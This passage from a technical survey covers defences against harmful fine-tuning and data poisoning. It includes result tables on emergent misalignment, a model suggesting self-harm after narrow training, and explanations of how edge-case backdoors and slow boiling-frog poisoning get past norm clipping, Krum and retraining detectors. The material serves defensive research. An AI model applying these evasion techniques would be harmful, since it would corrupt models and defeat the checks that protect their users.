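| Llama-2-7B | 52 / 19 / 11 | 85% / 78% / 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | 66 / 18 / 10 | 87% / 74% / 88% |
| Mistral-7B | 64 / 34 / 24 | 86% / 74% / 86% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 / 29 / 10 | 91% / 86% / 92% |

Versions of CWAC with only one of the two constraints also beat most rival methods, but the combination did best. The defence weakened with more harmful data or a higher learning rate. With Llama-2-7B and the film reviews, the harmful score rose from 10.5 when 5% of the training data was harmful to 30.8 when half of it was. When Peng and colleagues raised the learning rate to 0.0001, the score rose to 68. A company that runs the training can refuse such a high learning rate, so this result matters mainly if customers can choose the rate.

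### Penalties that adapt to the data

A defender can also penalise changes in the model's behaviour, which doesn't require identifying the safety-critical weights. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when the fine-tuned model gives every possible next word the same probability as the original model did, and grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge. The penalty applies whichever weights produce the change, so fine-tuning can't avoid it by changing different weights. But a fixed penalty discourages every change in behaviour, including the one the customer is paying for.

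Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026), in *Learning to Stay Safe*, adjust the penalty as training proceeds:

$$\ell_{\text{total}} = (1-\beta)\,\ell_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\ell_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta = \beta_{\min} + (\beta_{\max}-\beta_{\min})\,s$$

The risk score $s$ runs from 0 to 1. It comes either from a simple classifier that reads the model's activations before the model answers, or from a second language model that judges the answers. With bounds of 0.1 and 0.9, training would put 90% of the weight on learning the task for a harmless batch, and 90% on staying close to the original model for a clearly harmful one.

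They trained five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples for 20 passes. Plain fine-tuning produced attack success rates of 96% to 97%. With the adaptive penalty, the rates were 2% to 9%, close to those of the models before fine-tuning. Constrained SFT, an existing method with fixed constraints, produced rates of 4% to 14%, so adapting the penalty accounts for only a small part of the protection against openly harmful data.

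The risk score also has the same weakness as a filter. A critic that checks for harmful content would probably give a low score to Draganov and colleagues' ordinary-looking poison, so the penalty would stay near its minimum.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Emergent misalignment occurs when training on bad examples from one narrow domain makes a model misbehave generally, for instance when a model trained to write insecure code suggests self-harm in reply to everyday questions. Limiting the size of the weight update may not prevent this, because earlier research suggests that general misalignment takes a smaller change in the weights than misalignment in one domain only.

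Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared defences that a company could apply while fine-tuning a customer's model. None of them guards particular weights:

- The KL penalty has a fixed strength.
- LDIFS penalises changes in the model's internal activations.
- Persona-vector steering adds an "evil" direction to the activations during training, so that training has less need to move the weights that way. The developer removes it afterwards.
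- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is a malicious assistant, so that bad answers look like obedience to that instruction.
- Interleaving mixes good answers to general questions into the data, here 5% extra. The selected version uses answers that deliberately misaligned models find much less probable than an aligned model does, and leaves out refusals.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly bad answers about code, law, medicine and security. The first two columns of figures average the results over these four subjects. For the last column, they trained separately on a harmless but unusual task, algebra with the operators' meanings swapped, and averaged the results over its three harder levels.

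| Defence | Misaligned answers to general questions | Incoherent answers | Accuracy on swapped algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18% | 34% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1% | 0.3% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 18% | 34% |
| Persona vector | 0.8% | 4% | 35% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14% | 36% |
| Interleaving, random | 2.2% | 18% | 34% |
| Interleaving, selected | 1.0% | 13% | 36% |

The KL penalty prevented both the misalignment and the learning of the unusual task. It did no harm when the task was answering questions in Faroese, so the harm depends on how far the new task departs from what the model already does. Persona vectors did well in these tests but failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics normally raised a smaller model's accuracy from 66% to 91%, but with a strong persona vector, accuracy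 fell to 38%. Selected interleaving had the best overall balance. Most of these figures come from single runs.

The failure of LDIFS shows that keeping activations close to their old values doesn't automatically preserve safe behaviour. CWAC probably did better partly because it protects selected features on harmful prompts, while LDIFS constrains whole activations.

### Who sets the thresholds

In all of these methods, the developer or researcher sets the strictness, mostly by trying several values. Wei and colleagues tried counting from 0.1% to 90% of the weights as important. Hsu and colleagues let the user choose either $\tau$ or the number of layers to project. They found a good balance at about 11% of the layers in Llama-2-7B-chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so a setting that suits one model can be wrong for another. *SafeMERGE* (2025) applied Safe LoRA to other models and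 tuned $\tau$ between 0.1 and 1.0, almost its whole useful range. Kaczér and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by comparing misalignment with learning. In the adaptive method, the risk score adjusts $\beta$ automatically, but someone still has to choose the bounds on $\beta$.

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) recommends that the defender first set the highest acceptable level of harm, for example that of the original model, and then test whether training on harmful data can push the model past it. This depends on a trustworthy measure of harm. A model has strong resistance if no amount of such training pushes it past the limit, and weak resistance if doing so takes more training steps than the attacker can run. The tests should use harmful examples that were not used to build the defence, a wide range of learning rates, and attackers who know how the defence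 works. The defended model should also keep its general abilities and still be able to learn harmless tasks.

### When incoherence counts as harm

Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026) that a common safety measure can rate meaningless replies as unsafe. They fine-tuned four models on tasks with checkable answers, asked each model 1,840 harmful questions, and used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to judge the replies. Models that had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter often answered the harmful questions the same way. Llama Guard rated many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information.

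This complicates their Safe LoRA results. Each cell in the table gives task accuracy, then the share of replies rated harmful. "Most accurate" and "safest" mark the best results on those two measures across several training settings and stopping points.

| Model and task | Plain LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, most accurate | Safe LoRA, safest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 68% / 6.9% | 68% / 3.2% | 50% / 2.5% |
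| Llama-3.1-8B, science with reasoning | 74% / 3.6% | 70% / 6.7% | 68% / 3.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, mathematics | 73% / 8.5% | 79% / 6.9% | 78% / 6.6% |
| Qwen-3-8B, science with reasoning | 78% / 5.7% | 76% / 9.7% | 68% / 6.6% |
| Qwen-3-4B, multiple choice | 87% / 48.7% | 86% / 5.8% | 85% / 4.5% |

The largest apparent improvement is in the last row, where the judge is least reliable. Safe LoRA also made replies more coherent on the multiple-choice task, so some of the fall from 48.7% may come from the model regaining ordinary language rather than refusing more often. On the other tasks, Safe LoRA usually improved safety, often with some loss of accuracy, but it made both worse for Qwen-3-8B on the science task.

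The results also depended on the test questions and on when training stopped. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B appeared safer than the original model on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another. Harmfulness generally rose in the first one or two passes through the data and fell later.

The same problem could affect the comparison between CWAC and AsFT, because two of the three tasks call for very short answers. The problem cannot easily explain the whole result, since harmful scores after plain fine-tuning were also high for mathematics, where answers are longer. Wei and colleagues counted every reply without a typical refusal phrase as a successful attack, so an incoherent reply would count there too.

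Kaczér and colleagues scored coherence separately, but they measured misalignment with only eight questions, each in three formats. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, use 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour. They also track coherence, general ability and refusals, and compare most of the misaligned models with controls trained on good answers to the same prompts. Across eight models and thirteen datasets, they found that models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in quite different ways. They also cite evidence that some defences leave a model that passes the standard tests but still misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training data.

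## Rare but valid examples: what filtering and clipping cost

An outlier filter removes the most unusual examples, whether they are poisoned or clean, and clipping shortens the largest gradients, which often come from examples unlike the rest. The case for filtering assumes that the clean examples it removes are worth little, which would usually be true if they were a random 1% of the clean data. The houseboat in the earlier table, however, may be the only one in the records. If a filter discards it, the model has to price the next houseboat as if it were a house.

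### What one example is worth

Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* makes it possible to calculate this cost, on the assumption that a learner cannot predict well for a subgroup until it has seen an example from it. If $\alpha$ is a subgroup's frequency and $n$ the number of training examples, the subgroups that appear exactly once in the data have an average frequency of

$$\tau_1 = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

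If the trained model gets $k$ of these single examples wrong, its expected error is at least $k\tau_1$ above the best achievable.

Suppose a dataset holds 10,000 house sales. Common types of home make up 80% of the market. Another 10% is split evenly among 1,000 unusual types, each making up one sale in 10,000, and the last 10% among 100,000 very rare types, each making up one sale in a million. About 368 of the unusual types and 990 of the very rare types will appear exactly once in the dataset. The 368 examples of unusual types prepare the model for 3.7% of future sales, and the 990 examples of very rare types prepare it for only 0.1%.

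Discarding all 1,358 single examples could therefore lower accuracy by 3.8 points, with the 368 accounting for 3.7 of them. But the 368 can't be identified from the data, since each example is the only one of its kind, so the model has to fit the nearly useless examples as well to gain those 3.7 points.

A model that memorises rare valid examples also has to fit lone examples with wrong labels, so memorising is worthwhile only while most labels are right. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* cautions that it can make a model worse when many labels are wrong.

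Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subgroups. The subgroups' frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the training examples are then the only one from their subgroup. With ten classes, the best achievable error is roughly 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

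These figures depend on the assumption that a model needs a training example from each subgroup. A model trained on houses and boats might price a houseboat reasonably well even if its training data included no houseboats.

### Removing the memorised images

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They measured how much a network's answer on a training example depends on having trained on it:

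$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training without } i]$$

An image's memorisation score is how much more often networks label it correctly when they were trained on it than when they were not. Measuring this directly for every image would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the images, so about 1,400 networks had seen any given image and 600 had not. If 95% of the first group and 40% of the second label an image correctly, its score is 0.55.

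About 32% of the images scored 0.3 or more for memorisation. Removing them lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. The memorised images included mislabelled and ambiguous ones as well as rare valid ones, yet as a group they contributed more to accuracy than randomly chosen images did. The difference is fairly small, though, and most filters remove far less than a third of the data.

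Feldman and Zhang also looked for memorised training images that each raised a model's chance of classifying a particular test image correctly by at least 15 percentage points. In ImageNet, 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set, depended on at least one such training image, and 1,298 of them depended on only one.

In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, 888 of the 10,000 test images depended on particular training images. Feldman and Zhang removed those training images, at most 1,015 of 50,000. Accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and nearly all of the loss was on the 888 test images, where accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%. Removing 2% of the data can therefore lower accuracy by more than 2 points, depending on which examples are removed.

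Part of this effect comes from how the datasets were assembled. The strongest influences were almost always between near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, pairs that would rarely occur in use. But more than 80% of the influences were weaker, and most of those linked similar images from different series. The effect also depends on how varied the data are. Among handwritten digits, only 33 test images depended strongly on a memorised example.

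*An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) was the first to test the theory empirically on language tasks, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* counts the results as support. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorised examples can also help a model with new combinations of rare features. For instance, a model that had memorised one houseboat and one thatched cottage might do better on a thatched houseboat.

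Another experiment by Feldman and Zhang is relevant to filters that score a network's internal representations, such as spectral signatures. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its representation and retrained only the last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images then counted as memorised, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen network already placed the memorised images close to others of their class. A filter that uses such a representation may therefore keep many rare images, but it may also keep mislabelled images that the network has memorised.

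### Why a better detector can be a worse filter

Rare examples help a classifier but can harm an anomaly detector. In *How Low Can You Go?*, Meissen, Getzner and colleagues (2023) trained detectors on normal images only, using either the full set or a small selection of typical ones. In 25 of 67 categories, a detector trained on 25 or fewer selected images beat one trained on the full set.

In one test, the normal images were chest X-rays of healthy patients. A detector trained on the full set gave a diseased X-ray a higher anomaly score than a healthy one 78% of the time. A detector trained on 25 hand-picked X-rays did this 81% of the time. The least useful training images showed severe deformations, implants, access tubes or poor contrast. Meissen and colleagues suggest that rare normal images can lie close to diseased ones, so a detector that learns to accept these rare images also accepts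 some diseased ones.

They argue that a detector should flag such images for a doctor to check, because a diagnostic system is likely to get them wrong. But when the detector filters training data, flagging an image of a healthy patient with an implant removes an example the diagnostic system could have learned from. Detection accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much a filter harms the model.

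### Poison planted among rare inputs

An attacker can exploit this by aiming a backdoor at rare inputs. In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) built five of these, which they call edge-case backdoors, in federated learning. Such a backdoor makes the model misjudge inputs that it would normally get right but that rarely occur in training or test data.

| Task | Rare inputs | What the attacker wants |
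|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects (CIFAR-10) | Southwest Airlines planes | "Truck" |
| Reading handwritten digits | 7s from old Swedish church records | "1" |
| Recognising objects (ImageNet) | People in traditional Cretan dress | An unrelated label |
| Judging the sentiment of tweets | Praise for the film director Yorgos Lanthimos | "Negative" |
| Predicting the next word | Sentences about Athens | A word that makes the sentence negative |

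The attacks worked when the attacker controlled as few as 0.5% to 1% of participants. Updates from honest participants barely alter what the attacker has changed, as with the rare words in Yoo and Kwak's attack.

Rare inputs can also require a smaller change to the weights. Suppose an attacker changes one layer's weights by $\Delta$, so as to alter the layer's output by $c$ on a rare input $x$ and leave it the same on an ordinary input $x'$. Then $\Delta x = c$ and $\Delta x' = 0$, so

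$$\|\Delta\| \ge \frac{\|c\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

If $c$ has length 6, the change must have a length of at least 3 when the two inputs are 2 apart, but only 0.3 when they are 20 apart. A backdoor for inputs far from the ordinary data is therefore more likely to fit within a norm limit.

Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the attack. In the simplest, the attacker trains in the ordinary way on a mixture of normal and mislabelled rare examples. In the second, the attacker also repeatedly pulls the model back to within a fixed distance of the server's model, which keeps the update within the permitted length. In the third, the attacker does all this and then enlarges the update as far as the limit allows.

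The simplest version of the attack got past norm clipping and RFA, which replaces the average of the updates with a kind of median. Krum, which keeps only the update closest to the others, blocked it on CIFAR-10 and tweets, the two tasks for which Wang and colleagues describe the results. Multi-Krum, which keeps several close updates, blocked it only on CIFAR-10. The versions that controlled the update's length could get past every defence tested against them. Krum sometimes even strengthened the attack, because when it selected the attacker's update it discarded all the honest ones.

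Wang and colleagues then checked what Krum does to honest participants with unusual data. They divided the Southwest planes between the attacker and ten honest participants, who correctly labelled theirs as planes. Krum never accepted an update from any of the eleven. It keeps only one of ten updates per round, so any participant's update would be rejected in most rounds, but it did accept updates from other participants. Multi-Krum occasionally accepted updates from the honest participants with Southwest planes, but only when several of them took part in the same round.

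In another test, one of 90 honest participants held 588 extra, correctly labelled photographs of planes from a different airline, WOW. Krum blocked the simplest version of the attack, but the resulting model was poor at recognising WOW planes. Without a defence, the model did better on these planes but also learned the backdoor. Adding noise to the model suppressed the backdoor, but as the noise increased, accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell more than overall accuracy.

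This is worse than an ordinary trade-off between safety and accuracy, because Krum rejected honest participants for having unusual data, while a skilled attacker could still get an update accepted by controlling its length.

### How clipping affects small groups

Clipping can reduce what a model learns about a small group, even though it keeps every example in the training set. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) studied training that clips each example's gradient and adds noise. They reduced the number of 8s in a set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each of the other digits.

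Without clipping or noise, the network classified 97% of 8s correctly. Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered this to 93%, and the two together lowered it to 77%. For 2s, the combination lowered accuracy only from 99% to 98%.

A batch of 256 images contained two or three 8s and about 28 of each other digit. With a clipping limit of 1, the combined gradient of the 8s could have a length of at most 3, compared with 28 for the 2s, and both were subject to the same amount of noise. Because the network learned the 8s slowly, their gradients stayed large. Their average length was still about 110 at the end of training, so clipping removed about 99% of it.

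Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found the same pattern in groups of people. They trained one classifier on 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and another on 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. In both cases, accuracy fell much more for the smaller group.

Clipping does most of its harm by changing the gradient's direction. Suppose nine common examples have the gradient (1, 0) and one rare example has (0, 9). Their average is (0.9, 0.9), which gives the two directions equal weight. If the program clips each gradient to length 1, the average becomes (0.9, 0.1), and the rare example's direction gets one ninth of the weight of the common one. Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, measured the effects of changing length and direction separately on a dataset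 of digits with few 8s. Accuracy on the 8s was 93.5% when clipping affected only the length of the batch gradient, and 84.1% when it affected only the direction.

Esipova and colleagues therefore propose a form of private training that preserves the direction and doesn't require group labels. They report that it reduces both the loss of accuracy and the differences between groups. However, it would lose much of clipping's benefit as a defence against poison. If the gradient (0, 9) comes from a mistyped or planted example, the defender wants to shrink its share of the average.

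Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, give each group its own clipping limit:

$$C_k = C_0\left(1 + \frac{m_k/b_k}{m/b}\right)$$

Here $C_0$ is the basic limit, $m_k/b_k$ is the share of group $k$'s gradients in the batch that exceed it, and $m/b$ is the same share for the whole batch. If 60% of the 8s exceed a basic limit of 1, compared with 20% of all digits, the limit for 8s becomes 4. (The program adds noise to these counts to protect privacy.)

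The table shows how many points of accuracy each method lost compared with ordinary training. Like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, Xu and colleagues used digits with only 500 8s, but they used a lower learning rate, which may be why standard private training did so much worse in their experiment.

| Method | Loss on 8s | Loss on 2s | Loss overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same limit for all, $C = 1$ | 68.1 | 7.1 | 10.8 |
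| Same limit for all, $C = 5$ | 11.0 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| Weighting examples by group size | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| Separate limit for each group | 4.3 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Weighting by group size made the losses equal, but mainly by making the 2s worse. It also relies on small groups losing the most, which isn't always the case. In a census dataset about income, men made up two-thirds of the records but lost 7.4 points under standard private training, while women lost 2.8. The men's gradients were larger. Separate limits for each group reduced the losses to 2.9 points for men and 1.6 for women.

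Separate limits require a group label for every example, and an attacker may be able to choose that label. In this experiment, the limit for 8s rose to nearly 3, so an attacker who labelled poisoned images as 8s would have had almost three times the influence per image that the basic limit allows.

### Filters on web text

The image experiments measured how removing examples affected the model, but recent studies of web text mostly measure only what filters remove. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 automated language, toxicity and quality filters on web pages. Thirteen were more likely to remove African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, than White Mainstream English.

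Filtering with a simple word list can have a similar effect. The public dataset C4 comes in two versions, one filtered with a list of blocked words and one not. Deas and colleagues counted 447,032 documents in African American Language in the unfiltered version and 280,604 in the filtered one, a loss of 37%. The whole dataset shrank by only about 8%.

These figures rely on a classifier that often misidentifies the variety. Three native speakers checked a sample from C4 and found features of the variety in only 23% of the texts that the classifier had rated most confidently. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names, which there is good reason to filter out. The comparison of 16 filters also used texts that the classifier had rated highly, so it may overstate the bias against real speakers. Removing a text is also not always a loss, since the native speakers judged 29%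 of the texts left in C4 inappropriate for a language model to generate.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines how four filters treat sentences that mention gender or regional origin. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, a list of sexual words used for C4 matched 77% of those about transgender people and 49% of those about cisgender people (people who are not transgender). A list of slurs matched a smaller share of the sentences about transgender people (3.5%) than of those about cisgender people (5.7%). These rates don't give the chance that an ordinary sentence is removed, because they leave out sentences that no filter flagged.

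Two annotators would have kept 88.5% of the filter-flagged sentences they read. One of these sentences, which a toxicity classifier had flagged, described how doctors examine warts. Stranisci and colleagues oversampled sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the share among all flagged sentences could differ.

These studies are fairly good evidence that common filters remove text unevenly. Neither study trained a model on the filtered text, so they don't show how much worse a model becomes for the people affected. Feldman's theory also applies only loosely to a whole dialect. After filtering, C4 still had hundreds of thousands of documents classified as African American Language, so a model trained on it isn't relying on a single example. The theory better fits rare facts and narrow subjects that appear in one or two documents.

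### Ways to reduce the cost

A filter can use a separate threshold for each group to avoid removing too many rare but valid examples. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 houses and 20 houseboats, and the filter removes the most unusual 5%. With a common threshold, the 51 rejected records could include every houseboat. If each group has its own threshold, the filter removes 50 houses and one houseboat.

Filtering each sample against its own group requires reliable group labels and enough members in each group to show what is normal for it, so it can't help the only houseboat in a dataset. It also makes small groups easier to attack. Twenty planted houseboats would be 2% of the whole dataset but half of their group, and even the median can fail when half the samples are planted.

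Another option is to keep suspect examples but multiply their gradients by a weight below 1. Per-example clipping already does this to any gradient $g$ longer than the threshold $c$, by giving it the weight $c/\|g\|$. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, clipping alone lowered accuracy on the 8s by 4 points, whereas deleting all 500 training 8s would have left the network none to learn from.

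But down-weighting also keeps poisoned examples in the training data. If influence adds up, a weight of 0.4 gives 250 poisoned documents the effect of 100, which was too few in Souly and colleagues' gibberish experiment. An attacker could restore the effect of 250 by submitting 625. Down-weighting therefore makes most sense when the suspect examples are more likely to be rare but valid than malicious, or when the attacker can't easily add more.

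Collecting more rare data helps both the model and the filter, because isolated examples are joined by similar ones. In the invented housing market, increasing the dataset from 10,000 sales to 50,000 would leave only about 34 of the 1,000 unusual types with a single example. Discarding every example that is the only one of its type would then lower accuracy by about 0.8 points instead of 3.8.

Adding correctly labelled examples of the rare inputs also weakens a backdoor aimed at them. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the attack became less effective as honest participants held more of the rare inputs, although it was still fairly strong when they held half of them. These examples help because they pair the attacked inputs with the correct answers, whereas the clean data that strengthened the poison in Clarke and colleagues' experiments did not contain the trigger.

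The new data must come from a source the attacker can't also use, and the developer has to know which groups are missing. Suitable data may also be scarce. Deas and colleagues found that 11 of the 16 filters favoured transcripts of natural conversation in African American Language over song lyrics and social media posts, but few such transcripts are available online.

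## Distribution shift: telling changed conditions from an attack

The houseboat was a rare sale in a stable market. When the market changes, ordinary sales look unusual too, and a filter may reject most of the data the model now needs.

### What can shift

Conditions can change in three basic ways, which often occur together. The table shows them for a company's spam filter, where $x$ is a message and $y$ is its label, spam or legitimate.

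| What changes | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs | $p(x)$ changes, $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same | The company opens an office in Madrid, and much of its mail is now in Spanish |
| The label frequencies | $p(y)$ changes, $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same | Spammers send twice as much of their usual spam |
| The relation between the two | $p(y \mid x)$ changes | Staff start to want a newsletter that they used to mark as spam |

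These changes affect different filters. Mail in a new language scores high on distance and perplexity. A change in label frequencies alters the size of each class, which makes any rule based on relative size unreliable. When staff change their minds about the newsletter, the messages look the same as before, so a filter that scores only inputs does not flag them. A training-loss filter flags them as wrongly labelled because the model learned the old labels.

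Korycki and Krawczyk (2020), in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, write that a model has to respond at once when the relation between inputs and labels changes, because its old rules are now wrong. A change in the inputs alone may do less harm, but it can still cause false alarms and needless retraining.

### Passing disturbances and lasting changes

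Suppose a filter is fitted to sensor readings with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and accepts readings within three standard deviations, from 4 to 16. If a fault pushes the readings up to around 17 for an hour, the filter should reject them. But if the true mean moves permanently to 17, with the same spread, the filter rejects about 69% of the valid readings. The ones it accepts average about 14.7, because only readings below 16 get through. A model trained on them will be biased towards low values, and collecting more data through the same filter won't correct the bias.

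The first reading of 17 is the same whether the cause is a brief fault or a lasting change. Waiting for more readings helps to tell the two apart, but if the change is lasting, the model is out of date in the meantime. An attacker can also keep sending false readings, so a change that lasts isn't necessarily real.

Limits on weight updates cause a similar delay. If a model's estimate of the mean can move by at most 0.1 per update, it needs at least 70 updates to get from 10 to 17. If the estimate must stay within 5 of a trusted checkpoint's value of 10, it can never reach 17.

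The filter can recover by recomputing its mean and standard deviation from the readings it accepted. Its range then becomes roughly 11.6 to 17.8, and it accepts 66% of the next large batch and 92% of the one after that. This works only if the original filter accepts enough of the new readings. If the mean of the readings had jumped to 25, it would have accepted about three in a million.

### Fixed and rolling reference sets

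A fixed reference set becomes outdated, but one updated with new data can shift in response to an attack as easily as to a real change in conditions. In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) calculated how fast an attacker can shift such a set. They studied a simple detector of attacks on web servers, which accepts a request if it lies within a distance $r$ of the average of its reference data. The attacker wants it to accept a malicious request that lies outside this region. The best strategy is to keep submitting requests on the edge of the region, in the direction of the malicious one. Each accepted request moves the average slightly, so the next can be placed further in that direction.

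Let $n$ be the number of reference examples at the start and $D_i$ the distance, in units of $r$, that the average has moved after $i$ planted requests. If the detector keeps all its data forever, then

$$D_i \le \ln\left(1 + \frac{i}{n}\right)$$

If it keeps a window of fixed size, and each new request replaces a random old one, the expected movement is

$$D_i = \frac{i}{n}$$

With 1,000 reference examples, moving the average by $5r$ takes about 147,000 planted requests in the first case and 5,000 in the second. Discarding the old example nearest to the new one didn't help much, because the attack still progressed in proportion to the number of planted requests.

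Keeping all past examples is safer, but it slows adaptation to legitimate changes. Suppose normal traffic changes and the detector accepts all of it. If it starts with $n$ examples and never forgets any, it needs $9n$ new ones to move 90% of the way to the new average. With a fixed window of $n$ examples, it needs about $2.3n$.

Kloft and Laskov found a better protection in limiting the attacker's share of the data, $\nu$. Honest requests pull the average back towards its old position, and the pull gets stronger as the average moves away. The two forces balance at an expected displacement of

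$$D = \frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

however long the attack continues. An attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can therefore move the average by only about $0.05r$. For 20 kinds of real attack on web servers, the share needed ranged from about 5% to 15%. The formula predicted 15.2% for one of them, and in a simulation that attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%.

The result assumes that the average of normal traffic stays the same. If that average drifts a distance $s$ towards the malicious request, measured in the same units, the attacker can reach $s + \nu/(1-\nu)$.

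A longer version of the work, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), adds a bound for detectors with a limited false positive rate. As an attacker moves the average, the detector starts to reject legitimate requests on the far side, so the operator can stop the updates when false alarms rise. But false alarms also rise when conditions change without an attack. In the sensor example, the false positive rate rose to 69% without any attack, and stopping the updates would have kept it there.

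### Poisoning a little more each week

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) attacked a detector that monitored a backbone network for sudden floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a victim. Like the subspace score described earlier, the detector learned the few directions in which traffic normally varies and flagged whatever didn't fit them. Every week it discarded the traffic it had flagged and retrained on the rest.

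The attacker sends extra traffic along the route of the planned flood so that the detector learns to treat large variations there as normal. Rubinstein and colleagues call this a Boiling Frog attack when the extra traffic grows slowly from week to week. An attack that raised average traffic on the affected links by 5% a week increased the detector's miss rate from 3.67% to 50% in three weeks. Reaching 50% in a single week took a traffic increase of about 18%.

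The weekly cleaning did little to stop the poisoning. Under the slower schedules, the detector rejected only about 5% of the planted traffic. When traffic grew by 15% a week, it rejected much more at first, but the rate fell to the same level after about a month. By then, the poison that got through had changed the detector's model of normal traffic. Keeping more directions of variation didn't protect the detector either, as the group had reported in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (2008).

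ANTIDOTE, the defence proposed by Rubinstein and colleagues, replaces the detector's averages and variances with medians and median deviations. They report that it greatly reduced the effect of poisoning and did little harm when there was none. They tested the multi-week attack on simulated traffic whose normal pattern stayed the same from week to week, because the six months of real traffic changed too much for the original detector to work reliably. They write that a learner cannot tell harmless drift from poisoning under such changing conditions.

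### Drift detectors and their blind spots

A drift detector raises an alarm when recent data differ from a reference window. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes each type of window misses, even with unlimited data and a perfect measure of difference:

- Two adjacent windows that slide along together miss any pattern that repeats with the length of the window. Comparing this week with last week can't reveal a weekly cycle.
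- A fixed reference window misses a later repeating pattern if its average matches the reference.
- A reference window that grows to include all past data misses changes within the initial period, if the data then settle at that period's average.

Tests on artificial data confirmed this. Neither the sliding windows nor a fixed reference of 100 samples detected a stream that repeated every 100 samples. A fixed reference of 150 samples did, because the average over one and a half cycles differs from the average over one full cycle.

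A detector's blind spots can be useful when a change is expected. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, where demand differs between weekdays and weekends. With one-day windows the detector flagged weekends, but with one-week windows it mainly flagged the leak. Combining detectors also helps, because a change then goes unnoticed only if all of them miss it. A defender could use a rolling reference for everyday filtering and a fixed one to measure total change since a trusted date. The fixed reference would expose a Boiling Frog attack once it had shifted the data far enough, though a legitimate trend would also raise an alarm.

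An attacker can also trigger false alarms in the detector. Korycki and Krawczyk describe how an attacker can plant data during a stable period to make a model adapt to a change that never happened, or during a real change to contradict the honest data and delay adaptation.

Korycki and Krawczyk gave random wrong labels to between 5% and 25% of the examples in twelve data streams. They used five standard detectors to trigger a classifier's retraining, and its accuracy often fell close to that of guessing as the share of wrong labels rose. Accuracy didn't fall sharply with their own detector, a small neural network that learns what the stream normally looks like and gives less weight to suspect examples. However, the attack wasn't designed to evade this detector, so the test resembles those on classifiers in which the attacker ignored the filter. Korycki and Krawczyk also assume that poison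 makes up only a small part of the stream.

### Models that keep adapting after deployment

Test-time adaptation updates a model on the inputs it receives in use, which have no labels. A common method, Tent, makes the model more certain of its own answers. It measures uncertainty by the entropy

$$E(x) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \ln p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to class $c$. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and $\ln C$ when it spreads its guess evenly over all $C$ classes. Tent adjusts only a small set of weights, in the normalisation layers. If the model is wrong, Tent makes it more confidently wrong, and in the worst case the model collapses and gives every image the same label.

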